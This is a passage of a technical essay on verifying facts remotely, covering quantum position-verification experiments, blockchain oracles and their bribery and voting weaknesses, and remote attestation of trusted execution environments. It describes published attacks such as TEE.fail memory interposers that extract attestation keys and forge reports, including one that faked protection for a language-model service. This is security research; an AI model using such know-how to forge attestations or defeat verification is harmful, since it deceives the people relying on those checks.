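In the teleportation attack, A₂ knows the basis as soon as V₂'s message arrives. To prevent this, newer protocols have each verifier send a string of n bits, and a public function f of both strings determines the basis. At 900 nanoseconds neither colluder knows the basis, so A₂ can't simply measure the teleported photon.

The honest prover still measures only one photon, but the colluders need more entanglement as the strings get longer. Bluhm, Christandl and Speelman proved, according to Behera and Goyal, that if f is a random function, colluders who each hold fewer than roughly n/2 qubits have a fixed chance of failing in every round. Repeating the rounds makes their success very unlikely. This favours the verifiers, because classical bits are much easier to produce than entangled qubits. However, a random function has no short formula, so the prover has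 to store its value for every pair of strings. A table for two 20-bit strings has 2⁴⁰ entries, or about a trillion.

Behera and Goyal propose making the timing unpredictable instead. The verifiers give the prover a qubit in advance, and at a random moment a randomly chosen verifier asks for it back. An honest prover stores the qubit and returns it. Colluders don't know which side will ask, so they have to teleport the qubit between them at almost every moment when a request might come, and each teleportation uses up an entangled pair. If time is continuous, no finite supply of pairs is enough. This does not contradict the general attack, which assumes a finite number of possible moments.

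Real clocks have a finite number of ticks, so in practice the colluders need a large but finite amount of quantum storage, which grows with the precision of the verifiers' clocks. The proof also assumes that colluders exchange only classical messages during the check. It doesn't cover colluders with a quantum link, who could keep replacing the pairs they use. Its constants are also far from practical. The proven limit on the colluders' chance of success shrinks by at best one part in ten million per round, so the verifiers would need more than 440 million rounds to bring it below 2⁻⁶⁴.

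### Experiments that trust the quantum equipment

The optics are demanding. In *Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons*, Kanneworff, Poortvliet and colleagues (2025) had the prover test whether photons from two verifiers had the same polarization. They simulated the distance with 200 metres of fibre and did not build the channel for returning answers. A perfect prover would always have recognized matching polarizations, but theirs did so only 48% of the time. Colluders without entanglement could reach 67%. Kanneworff and colleagues blamed their photon source and concluded that they could not yet claim fully secure position verification.

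In *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026) placed their verifiers about 2 km apart, with the prover roughly in the middle. Instead of single-photon sources, they used weak laser pulses that contained 0.52 photons on average. About one such pulse in ten contains two or more photons, so a colluder could keep one and forward another. The security calculation therefore assumes that colluders answer all of these multi-photon pulses perfectly.

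Each verifier sent 20 challenge bits, and the prover looked up the basis in a memory that held the full table of a trillion random bits. Each lookup took 117 nanoseconds. To reduce other delays, the team sent the challenges through hollow fibres, in which light travels almost as fast as in a vacuum. The longest delay beyond the travel time of light was 247.8 nanoseconds, which confines the prover to a range of 74.3 metres.

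Each run consisted of ten million rounds and took about five seconds. The prover passed all five runs, and a cheating prover's calculated chance of passing a run is at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Fan-Yuan and colleagues estimate that colluders would need at least ten million perfect entangled pairs per second, over a hundred times more than current technology can distribute. That margin could shrink, and colluders with good quantum memories could also collect pairs in advance. At the estimated rate, they would need about 50 million pairs for a five-second run.

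Photon loss limits the range of such systems. In *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (Kon, Bigagli and colleagues, 2026), the prover creates the entangled pair, keeps one photon and sends the other to a verifier. That photon must arrive before colluders near the verifier could know the measurement basis, so they can't use the basis to choose which photons to lose. The verifiers can therefore safely ignore rounds in which the fibre loses a photon.

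After less than 22 minutes of data collection, the experiment placed the prover within 58.1 metres of one verifier and 64.6 metres of the other. Its security was much weaker than in the laser experiment. The calculated chance of accepting a cheating prover was one in 100, assuming that colluders use the same attack in every round and can evaluate the function f only a limited number of times. The challenges were only four bits long. However, Kon, Bigagli and colleagues calculate that their design could work over more than 100 km with low-loss fibre, compared with 11.3 km for the system of Fan-Yuan and colleagues.

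Fan-Yuan and colleagues assume that a verifier's laser behaves as specified, and Kon, Bigagli and colleagues assume the same of a verifier's photon detectors. Researchers have attacked such equipment in related quantum systems, for example by blinding detectors with bright light.

### A Bell test between verifier and prover

A protocol is device-independent if its security does not depend on how the quantum equipment works inside. The verifiers judge the equipment only by its inputs and outputs, using a Bell test. In one such test, a game, two separated players each receive a random bit and answer with a bit, without communicating. To win, they must give different answers if both received a 1 and the same answer otherwise. Players who rely on prearranged answers win at most 75% of the time, but players who measure entangled qubits can win about 85%. A long-run score above 75% therefore shows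 that the players share entanglement.

In *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one of the verifiers and the prover play a game of this kind. Verifiers A and B were 195.1 metres apart, with the prover between them, 92.8 metres from B. In each trial, the team tried to produce a pair of entangled photons with a source at A. One photon stayed at A in a loop of fibre, and the other went to the prover. A and B each sent the prover one random bit. The prover's equipment measured its photon in one basis if the two bits were equal and in another if they differed, then sent the result to both verifiers. At almost the same time, A measured the stored photon in a randomly chosen basis.

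To cheat, two colluders on opposite sides of the prover's position would each have to get an answer to the nearer verifier in time, and their answers would have to match. Both sets of answers would also need the strong correlation with A's results that a Bell test detects. If the colluders share no entanglement beforehand, it is physically impossible for both sets to be correlated that strongly.

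The verifiers combine the evidence from many trials by multiplication. For each trial they calculate a number W, which is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if colluders of the assumed kind produced the data, whatever happened in earlier trials. The product over N trials then also has an expected value of at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 2⁶⁴ with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶⁴, so

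Pr(W₁ × W₂ × … × W_N ≥ 2⁶⁴) ≤ 2⁻⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

The verifiers accept the prover only if the product reaches 2⁶⁴. With an honest prover, W averages slightly more than 1, and the product becomes enormous over millions of trials.

Kavuri and colleagues analysed 335 runs from two days in 2024. Each run of the basic version, which assumes that colluders share no entanglement before a trial, lasted two minutes and included 30 million trials. The prover passed 224 of 232 runs. Runs of the extended version, which allows the colluders a little entanglement, lasted twice as long, and the prover passed 102 of 103.

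A classical check with the same delays could show only that someone was in a long region containing both verifiers and the space between them. The region in the quantum experiment was 4.53 times smaller by volume. Even without delays, a classical check could show only that someone was somewhere on the 195.1-metre line between the verifiers. The quantum region was about 79 metres long, 2.47 times shorter than that line.

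The limit on the colluders' entanglement is strict. Kavuri and colleagues measure entanglement on a scale where a perfect pair of qubits scores 1. The extended version allows colluders an average of 0.000008 per trial. The experiment's source produces a photon pair in about one trial in 350, so it scores only 0.002, which is still 250 times the limit. The paper describes an attack that uses two pairs of qubits, each with the same score as the source. The figure of 2⁻⁶⁴ therefore does not apply to colluders whose equipment is as good as the verifiers'.

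Longer challenges would help here too. The experiment used one bit per verifier. Kavuri and colleagues prove that with 229 bits per verifier and six times as many trials, colluders would need at least one entangled three-level quantum system per trial. With 999 bits, colluders with fewer than eight qubits would have to perform more than 120 quantum operations. The proofs apply to a function that is easy to compute, so the prover doesn't need an enormous table. However, the number of entangled qubits that colluders provably need grows only with the logarithm of the challenge length.

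If a run of the protocol passes, it shows that some device performed a quantum operation inside the region during at least one trial. The device's owner could be elsewhere and control it remotely. This result is narrower than the announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where the experiment took place, that quantum physics can verify "a Person's Location" (NIST, 2026).

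Buhrman and colleagues showed how to extend a position check to authenticate messages. The prover completes the check normally to send a 1 and sometimes withholds its answer to send a 0. With a suitable code, colluders can't turn one message into another without faking many correct answers.

### Classical verifiers and a quantum prover

Photon loss between verifier and prover would not matter if they exchanged only classical messages. The classical impossibility theorem does not rule out such a protocol if the prover's answer comes from a quantum measurement that nobody else can predict. The theorem's attack requires both colluders to run the prover's program and get the same answer, but a colluder on the other side can't reproduce the measurement result in time.

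Kaleoglu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Equivalence between Classical Position Verification and Certified Randomness*, connected position checks to a test in which a quantum device proves to a classical verifier that its output is random even to somebody who sees the same challenge and shares entanglement with the device. The prover is hard to build. According to Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games*, one earlier scheme requires an error-corrected quantum computer, and another requires random quantum operations and a classical calculation that grows exponentially.

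Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty replace the quantum computer with two devices that share entangled pairs and play the Bell game described above. Both can belong to one prover and stand in the same building. The verifiers send random strings, from which a hash function determines the bit each device receives. Each device sends its answer to both verifiers, who check that the two copies match and that the devices win often enough. For two devices and two verifiers on a line, colluders who win a fraction ω of the games, where ω is more than 3/4, must send mismatched copies in at least a fraction

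p ≥ (8/9)(ω − 3/4)²

of the rounds. At the highest score that quantum physics allows, this is almost 1%, which the verifiers would notice within a few thousand rounds. At a score of 76%, the formula guarantees only about nine mismatches in 100,000 rounds. Colluders may not get away with so few, because Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty also calculate stricter limits numerically. Still, the closer the honest devices' score is to 75%, the more rounds the verifiers need.

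Security also depends on the layout. Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty give an example in which three provers in a triangle play a game that entangled players can always win. Colluders can leave one prover's position empty, calculate the missing answer from the other two and still deliver it on time. Rotating the verifiers around the triangle or adding more combinations of questions prevents this.

No experiment has yet tested the scheme, though Bell tests already use the necessary entanglement sources and detectors. The proof treats the hash function as perfectly random, limits how often colluders can evaluate it, and assumes that the devices answer instantly. Real devices need processing time, so they would have to stand farther apart. Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty leave the exact distances to future work.

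### What the verifiers still have to trust

Device independence covers the photon source and the equipment that measures the photons. Kavuri and colleagues still assume that the verifiers' classical equipment is trustworthy, including the computers, clocks and recording devices. A false clock reading can make a distant device seem near, as in the attacks on ranging chips. Someone who can edit the stored results can fake a successful verification without a quantum device.

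The verifiers must also know their own positions. The calculation gives the prover's position relative to A and B, so an error in the surveyed position of either can shift or distort the region. The verifiers must keep intruders out of their laboratories, and the measuring station needs shielding because equipment of unknown design could otherwise leak its settings or results by radio.

The random numbers need the same protection. If colluders can predict the bits that A and B will send, they can work out the prover's basis in advance, measure the photon early and share the result before the verifiers expect an answer. If they can also predict A's choice of basis, they can prepare matching results for both sides and pass the Bell test without entanglement.

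## How blockchain oracles try to make false reports costly

Suppose the insurer turns the farmer's policy into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and pays automatically when its conditions hold. The payout depends on whether the temperature at the station exceeded 22°C, but the program can read only data already on the blockchain. An oracle must supply the reading, and whoever controls the oracle can decide who gets the money. The contract runs without the parties having to trust each other, but its result depends on a report that the blockchain cannot check. This is called the oracle problem. *Understanding the Blockchain Oracle Problem* (Caldarelli, 2020) traces the name to a Reddit post from before the launch of Ethereum, the blockchain that made smart contracts common.

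### Why the nodes cannot check the weather

The computers that maintain a blockchain, its nodes, each repeat every computation and must all get the same result. If each node asked the weather service separately, the answer might change between requests, and the nodes could disagree about whether the farmer had been paid. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gives this as the reason smart contracts don't fetch outside data themselves. Instead, the oracle writes one answer into the ledger and every node uses it. The nodes can check the oracle's signature, but they can't check whether the reported weather is correct.

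Adding nodes would not help, because the temperature at the station does not depend on what the nodes agree on. They can, by contrast, settle which of two payments came first, because the order in the ledger is whatever they agree it is.

### Proving which website sent the data

If the weather service publishes its readings online, the farmer can download them over TLS, the protocol behind "https". TLS lets the farmer check that the page came from the weather service and that nobody altered it on the way. But the farmer cannot prove this to the insurer, because the website and the farmer's browser authenticate their messages with a shared key, which the farmer could also use to authenticate a false page.

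Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, prevent this by withholding part of the key from the farmer until it is too late to cheat:

1. The farmer and a verifier set up the connection to the website together, and each holds only a share of the key. The website doesn't have to change anything.
2. They jointly compute the messages that request the page, without showing each other their shares.
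3. The farmer commits to the encrypted reply.
4. The verifier reveals its share. The farmer can now check the reply but can no longer replace it.
5. The farmer proves in zero knowledge that the reply contains a reading above 22.

In tests over a long-distance connection, the handshake took 2.85 seconds and the request 2.52 seconds. The proofs for three sample applications took 3 to 13 seconds.

A farmer could still quote a real page out of context. If the page lists 20.3°C for today and 22.3°C for yesterday, the farmer could truthfully report that "22.3" appears on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also require the prover to show where on the page the number appears.

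TLSNotary, a project of the Ethereum Foundation, splits the key in a similar way. TLSNotary's *Introduction* describes an optional notary, who takes part in the connection and signs a record that the farmer can show to others. They must trust the notary not to collude with the farmer, though they can ask for records from several notaries. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that proving a 100-kilobyte reply would require the farmer to upload about 39 megabytes, even after a planned improvement.

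Town Crier, an older system, runs the whole task inside a trusted execution environment. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the protected program logs in to the website, fetches the data, evaluates the statement and returns the result with a signed attestation. The survey calls this the only practical approach for large computations on private data. But its security depends on the processor, and Zhang and colleagues warn that breaking a single processor could expose the user's password. Several DECO-type systems are already in production, according to *πCreds* (2026).

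All these systems prove what a website sent. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server, "so R is the ground truth", where R is the server's response. If the farmer heats the thermometer and the weather service publishes 22.3°C, the proof will still be valid. TLSNotary's developers say their protocol doesn't solve the oracle problem, because a smart contract can't take part in the connection itself and has to trust a verifier to report the result.

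### The median of many reporters

A contract can reduce its dependence on any one oracle by asking several. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (Beniiche, 2020) describes the early design of Chainlink, now the dominant oracle network. A buyer specifies the question and the number of oracles. Operators bid for the job and attach a deposit that they lose if they misbehave. One contract records the operators' past performance to help select among them, and another combines their answers.

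The median is a good way to combine numerical reports. Suppose 21 reporters measure the air at 20.3°C, but one lies and reports 62.3°C. The average rises to 22.3°C, which triggers the payment, while the median stays at 20.3°C. Ten liars still cannot push the median outside the range of the honest reports, but eleven can set it to any value.

If each reporter errs independently with probability 0.05, the chance that exactly 11 are wrong is

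C(21, 11) × 0.05¹¹ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 1.03 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in a billion. Here C(21, 11) is the number of ways to choose 11 reporters out of 21. Larger wrong majorities add less than 5% to this figure.

Suppose that all 21 reporters read the same thermometer, and that it is corrupted with probability 0.01. The system then fails at least one time in a hundred, roughly nine million times as often as before. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or attack corrupts several supposedly independent measurements at once. Hiring a hundred more reporters would not bring the failure rate below 1%. Installing two more thermometers, far enough apart to fail independently, and assigning seven reporters to each of the three would work better. If the reporters made no errors of their own, the median would be wrong only when at least two thermometers were corrupted, which happens about once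 in 3,400 cases.

The reporters may not be independent either, because one person can run many of them under different names, and separate operators can collude. Beniiche therefore writes that decentralized oracles distribute trust among many participants but do not eliminate it.

### Deposits, disputes and votes

Many contracts depend on facts that no instrument reports, such as whether two governments have reached an agreement. Prediction markets, where people bet on such events, often leave the answer to people who have money at stake. Polymarket, one of the largest, uses an oracle called UMA. Kota describes the procedure:

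1. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond.
2. Others have between two hours and two days to dispute it. If nobody does, the answer becomes final. People dispute only about 1.5% of proposals.
3. Holders of the UMA token vote on disputed answers. They first commit to their votes and reveal them later, so that they can't copy each other. Voting takes two to four days, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

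Augur, an older prediction market, also lets disputes escalate to token holders, who stake tokens on competing outcomes.

Most cases never reach a vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) examined a managed version of UMA's oracle on Polymarket. In November 2025, a single address submitted 45% of the 27,378 proposals, and 99.9% of the first proposals in settled cases matched the final result. A proposal that nobody disputes automatically becomes the final result, so the 99.9% figure does not measure accuracy.

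Bonds and stakes are meant to make corruption unprofitable. Pasdar, Dong and Lee (2021), in *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns*, state the condition that an attack must cost more than it earns. If an attacker gains G from a false answer and loses L by bringing it about, the oracle is economically secure only if

L > G.

If 21 reporters each deposit 1,000 dollars, an attacker has to compensate 11 of them for their deposits, which costs 11,000 dollars. That is enough to protect a single policy worth 5,000 dollars. If a hundred such policies depend on the same reading, the attacker's gain G is 500,000 dollars and the deposits are far too small. Even the cheapest attack must cost more than G. A hair dryer to heat the sensor costs perhaps 30 dollars, and reporters who honestly pass on the resulting 22.3°C keep their deposits.

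Deposits deter lying only if the system can detect a lie. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, point out that when a token vote is final, the winning vote defines the correct answer, so attackers who win keep their stake. They may lose money if the scandal lowers the token's price, but that loss isn't tied to what they gained from a particular market, and it doesn't compensate the people they cheated. A lower price also makes the next attack cheaper. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to decide the result.

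Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can confiscate the stake behind false votes and use it to compensate users. The protocol accepts a disputed market only if the stake needed to control the vote is at least as large as the estimated gain from a false result. Voters also need a reward for checking the evidence. In simulations with past Polymarket and UMA data, a reward of about $120 or less was enough for 99% of the accepted markets, under baseline assumptions about the cost of checking. The condition L > G then depends on the reviewer, who has to find out the truth without relying on a vote.

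### A bribe that costs nothing

Voting systems of this kind usually reward people for agreeing with the majority, because they have no other measure of truth. Each voter has to guess how the others will vote. The truth is often the obvious answer for voters to agree on, but a false answer can be just as stable. If you expect everyone else to vote "hot", you can expect to lose money by voting "cool", even if "cool" is true.

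In *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, presents an attack devised by Andrew Miller that works even if everyone expects the others to be honest. Suppose the day was cool and voters earn 10 dollars for matching the majority. The attacker makes a binding promise to pay 11 dollars to everyone who votes "hot", but only if "hot" loses. A voter now faces these payoffs:

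| | You vote "cool" | You vote "hot" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "cool" | $10 | $11, from the attacker |
| Most others vote "hot" | $0 | $10 |

Voting "hot" pays more in both rows, so if the voters care only about money, they all vote "hot". "Hot" then wins, and the attacker owes nothing. Even if the plan fails, the attacker owes only 110 dollars at most, because with 21 voters, no more than ten can vote "hot" and still lose.

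Deposits raise this risk. If voters in the minority lose 1,000 dollars, the attacker has to promise each of them more than 1,010 dollars, or over 10,100 dollars for ten voters. A successful attack still costs the attacker nothing, but the attacker must convince voters that the money is available.

*The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) also considers letting a later round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the earlier one. An attacker can undermine this scheme by openly paying for a false result in some distant round, because voters in every earlier round will then expect a false result too. Voters could agree to split 51 to 49 in favour of the truth and collect some of the bribes, but each would earn more by switching to the false answer. Buterin concludes that a large enough attacker can still exploit many consensus systems.

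The argument assumes that voters care only about money and believe the attacker's promise. Buterin notes that Bitcoin's mining system has the same theoretical weakness and has survived, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic that attackers doubt they would succeed.

Spreading the votes among more people may not solve the problem. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that bribing many small miners can be cheap, because each one has little effect on the outcome and bears little of the damage. If token voters behave similarly, breaking up the large UMA holdings would make it harder for a few people to dictate a result but easier for an outsider to bribe voters for one.

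### Paying only for informative agreement

Peer prediction is a branch of economic theory about paying people for reports that nobody can check. Its methods still compare reporters with each other, but they try to make honest reports pay better than empty agreement. One method pays two reporters according to

(probability that they agree about the same day) − (probability that their reports on different days agree).

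If both reporters always answer "hot", they agree with probability 1 whether their reports are about the same day or different days, so they earn nothing. Now suppose half of all days are hot and each reporter has a separate thermometer that classifies a day correctly 90% of the time. Honest reporters agree about the same day with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Their reports on different days agree half the time, so they earn 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32.

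This removes the reward for giving the same answer every day, but not the reward for sharing a source. If both reporters copy the same website, and it shows a hot day half the time, they always agree about the same day and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than reporters with separate thermometers would earn, whether or not the website is right. An outside bribe can also exceed any payment the method offers.

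### Whether AI can solve the oracle problem

*Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) reviews several uses of AI in oracles, such as detecting abnormal prices, ranking reporters by their record and extracting facts from news articles. In a Chainlink experiment, a system based on GPT-4 correctly resolved about 89% of 1,660 prediction-market questions. Caldarelli concludes that AI can mitigate the oracle problem but "clearly" cannot solve it, because a model's answer cannot be more reliable than the data it receives.

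That conclusion is correct, because an AI model is one more test the verifier can apply to its view, and no test can distinguish two worlds that produce the same view.

Some of Caldarelli's other objections are weaker. Language models may answer the same question differently each time, and all nodes must get the same result, but the oracle can write one answer into the ledger, as it does for the weather. A second unreliable check reduces errors if it tends to fail in different cases from the first, so solving one black box with another is not "conceptually incoherent", as Caldarelli claims. An AI system could also request satellite images or readings from neighbouring stations, which an attacker would then have to falsify too.

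This helps less if the checks tend to fail together. Caldarelli expects language models to make the same mistakes because developers train them on similar data, and Kota's experiment supports this. Kota gave 1,189 resolved prediction-market questions to GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, which are small or old by late-2026 standards. The best model answered 82.42% correctly, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 83.43%. A majority vote of three models as good as the best one would have reached about 92% if their errors had been independent, but the correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, because confident models persuaded others to abandon correct answers.

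The three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and about one in 47 of those answers was wrong. Kota suggests settling such cases automatically and sending the rest to people. Newer models would probably make fewer reasoning mistakes, but Kota gave all three models the same search results, and a false article in those results could mislead newer models too.

### Institutions as oracles

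In a 2020 review, Caldarelli treats the oracle problem as largely institutional and argues that it matters less the more people trust the party that reports the data. A university that records its degrees on a blockchain is its own oracle. The record proves that the university issued the degree, but a bought degree would look just as authentic, so employers still rely on the university's reputation.

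If the party reporting the data has a reason to lie, designers can look for another that doesn't. Caldarelli (2022), in *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications*, describes a dairy cooperative in northern Italy that wanted to protect its cheese from counterfeiters. The cooperative controlled its own production data and could have falsified it, so the project registers only products whose origin an outside body certifies, and a consultant uploads the data. Caldarelli recommends that every such project publish a "trust model" that explains how it collects and transmits data, why the participants have no incentive to cheat, and when the system could fail.

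Deposits and votes leave out the role of reputation, licensing and courts. A certifier can lose its reputation or licence for a false report, and a court can establish the facts without asking a majority of token holders. Courts are also needed to enforce the result, because a smart contract can transfer the title to a house but cannot remove a previous owner who refuses to leave.

Once both parties trust the certifier, the blockchain adds little more than a public record that nobody can alter. Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, doesn't use a decentralized oracle. Its staff check outcomes against sources named in advance, and a committee decides ambiguous cases. Customers have to trust one company, and that company has to devote staff to every market.

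The technology matters even when the institution is honest. A national weather service has no obvious reason to report a falsely high temperature for the farmer's benefit, but it still needs thermometers that the farmer cannot reach.

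## Remote attestation and the laboratory attacks on it

Even if the weather service keeps its thermometers out of the farmer's reach, somebody has to run the program that reads the log and decides whether to pay. Suppose the farmer and the insurer rent a server to run it. The farmer doesn't want the server's owner to read the log, and the insurer doesn't want the owner to change the program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent both. In remote attestation, the processor signs a report that lets the farmer and the insurer check that the server has a genuine TEE and is running the program they agreed on.

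### From the factory to a signed report

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares a physical server with others. The server's owner still controls the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, but TDX should stop the hypervisor from reading or changing the protected one. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe how attestation works on these machines, and Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to check the result:

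1. Intel puts a different secret into every processor at the factory. From this secret and the version of its security software, the processor derives a signing key. Intel issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents. This hash is called a measurement. Four registers then record the software that loads afterwards.
3. The insurer sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The virtual machine puts it into a 64-byte field of the report, so an old report will not pass.
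4. The processor assembles the report. A small Intel program on the same server, the quoting enclave, checks it and signs it with an attestation key. A second Intel program has already certified that key with the chip's key from step 1.
5. The insurer follows the signatures from Intel's root key to the chip's key, the attestation key and the report. The insurer also checks that Intel has not revoked any of the certificates, that the nonce is correct, and that the measurements match the agreed program.

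Software can't overwrite the registers in step 2. It can only extend them, so that

new value = hash(old value, hash of the new component).

A server can reach the expected final value only by loading the same components in the same order, unless someone breaks the hash function.

The insurer must know the correct measurements in advance. Google publishes signed reference values for its firmware, the software that starts the virtual machine. But it doesn't publish the source code, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The insurer can therefore confirm that the server started with Google's firmware, but would have to reverse-engineer the firmware to find out what it does.

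### Who has to be honest

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's counterpart to TDX, lists what SEV-SNP's users must trust, and the list for TDX is much the same. The chipmaker must keep its root key safe, certify only genuine processors and build them correctly. The encryption, hash and signature algorithms must be secure. Whoever houses the server must not attack it physically, for example by probing its memory or opening the chip. In a commercial data centre, the company that owns the building usually runs the hypervisor too, so its customers rely on its guards and technicians even though they assume its software may be hostile.

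The parties also depend on whoever wrote the program, because attestation shows which code the server loaded, not whether the code is correct. If a typo makes the program pay out above 12°C instead of 22°C, the attestation report will still be valid.

The check may also miss some code. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware and can contain small programs. The Ritual engineer's survey describes an attack called BadAML, in which such programs read and change the virtual machine's private memory. TDX can measure the tables, but at the time of the survey Google published no signed reference values for them.

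Inputs are another gap in attestation. Intel's older TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects only part of a program, called an enclave, and an ordinary program outside passes data to it. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that attestation normally covers the enclave but not the outside program. Somebody could write an outside program that adds three degrees to every reading, and the enclave's report would still be valid.

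Sasaki and colleagues add a monitoring program that hashes the program outside the enclave whenever that program calls the enclave. The verifier must also trust the monitor, the firmware and the core of the operating system. This protects a reading once it has reached the server, but it doesn't prevent someone from heating the weather station's sensor with a hair dryer.

Finally, the report doesn't contain the server's location, so a TDX server in the farmer's barn and one in a guarded data centre can produce equally valid reports. This matters because both are secure only if nobody tampers with the hardware.

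### Deterministic memory encryption

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, so a TEE encrypts the data it sends there. On current Intel and AMD servers, this encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. In a paper on memory protection, Intel (2025) compares the method to using a separate codebook for each 16-byte block.

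Suppose the payout program writes either "pay" or "do not pay" to the same block every evening and leaves the rest of the block unchanged. Someone watching the memory sees only two different ciphertexts. Once they learn one day's outcome, they can work out every other day's without breaking the encryption.

Intel suggests that programmers add random values to such blocks. If the program includes 64 fresh random bits in each write, the ciphertext will almost never repeat, but those bits take up half the block. Intel also states that neither of its two protection modes prevents physical attackers from replaying old data. An attacker who can write to the memory could restore yesterday's ciphertext, and the program might then read yesterday's temperature as today's.

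Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers didn't have this weakness, because they varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) explains that Intel adopted the deterministic method for servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

### Three attacks on server memory

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

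| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does | TEEs attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker reach protected data through an address that should be unrelated to it. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Birmingham, says it builds on their 2024 BadRAM attack. Battering RAM gets around the software fixes that Intel and AMD made in response to BadRAM.

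TEE.fail was the first of the three to work on DDR5, the memory in the newest servers. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and about 15 according to the Ritual engineer.

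On Intel servers, the program that uses the chip's signing key keeps its data in ordinary memory. Chuang and colleagues recovered this key by observing the encrypted data during a single signing operation. The servers had all of Intel's security updates, and attestation gave them the highest status, "UpToDate". With the key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as "UpToDate".

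The forgeries also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which run most large AI models. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Chuang and colleagues forged the report for that virtual machine and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, a kind of relay attack. They could then run a language-model service without TEE protection while its users received valid attestations.

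Protecting the attestation keys better would not be enough. The blockchain Secret runs private contracts in SGX, and all its validators share one master key. Chuang and colleagues took a key from the memory of Secret's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without forging a report. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys that a virtual machine was using, even though AMD's newest defence against such attacks was active. That defence hides the encrypted data from the hypervisor but not from someone with equipment attached to the memory module.

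One stolen key can affect people who have never used the server it came from. Suppose an insurer accepts reports from any of n genuine processors, and attackers have secretly extracted the key of each one with probability q. If these thefts are independent, the chance that somebody can forge an acceptable report is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With a million processors and q equal to one in 100,000, this probability is more than 99.99%. If the insurer accepts only ten particular processors with the same q, it is about one in 10,000.

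### What the makers can and cannot fix

Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not protect against physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected chips, including fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations. When the researchers disclosed the attack, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

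The makers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers or other customers. It is little help to someone who uses a TEE because they don't trust the server's owner. Several blockchain networks let any machine with a valid attestation join, wherever it was. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join Secret's test network and received the secret seed that its nodes share.

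Current chips will remain vulnerable. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode updates, the usual way to correct a processor after sale, can't change the memory encryption. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix the flaw. A new design would have to vary the encryption with every write and still support the large memories that servers need.

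Intel can revoke a stolen key if it learns of the theft, but a thief who keeps the theft secret may use the key for years. The TEE.fail researchers built a program that issued fake attestations with a genuine key, and Intel revoked that key in November 2025. Verifiers that had stored an older revocation list would still accept the fakes until they updated it.

Physical access isn't always necessary either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. It runs unauthorized code on the chip's security processor and extracts the seed from which the chip derives the key that signs its reports.

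### Tying a report to a data centre

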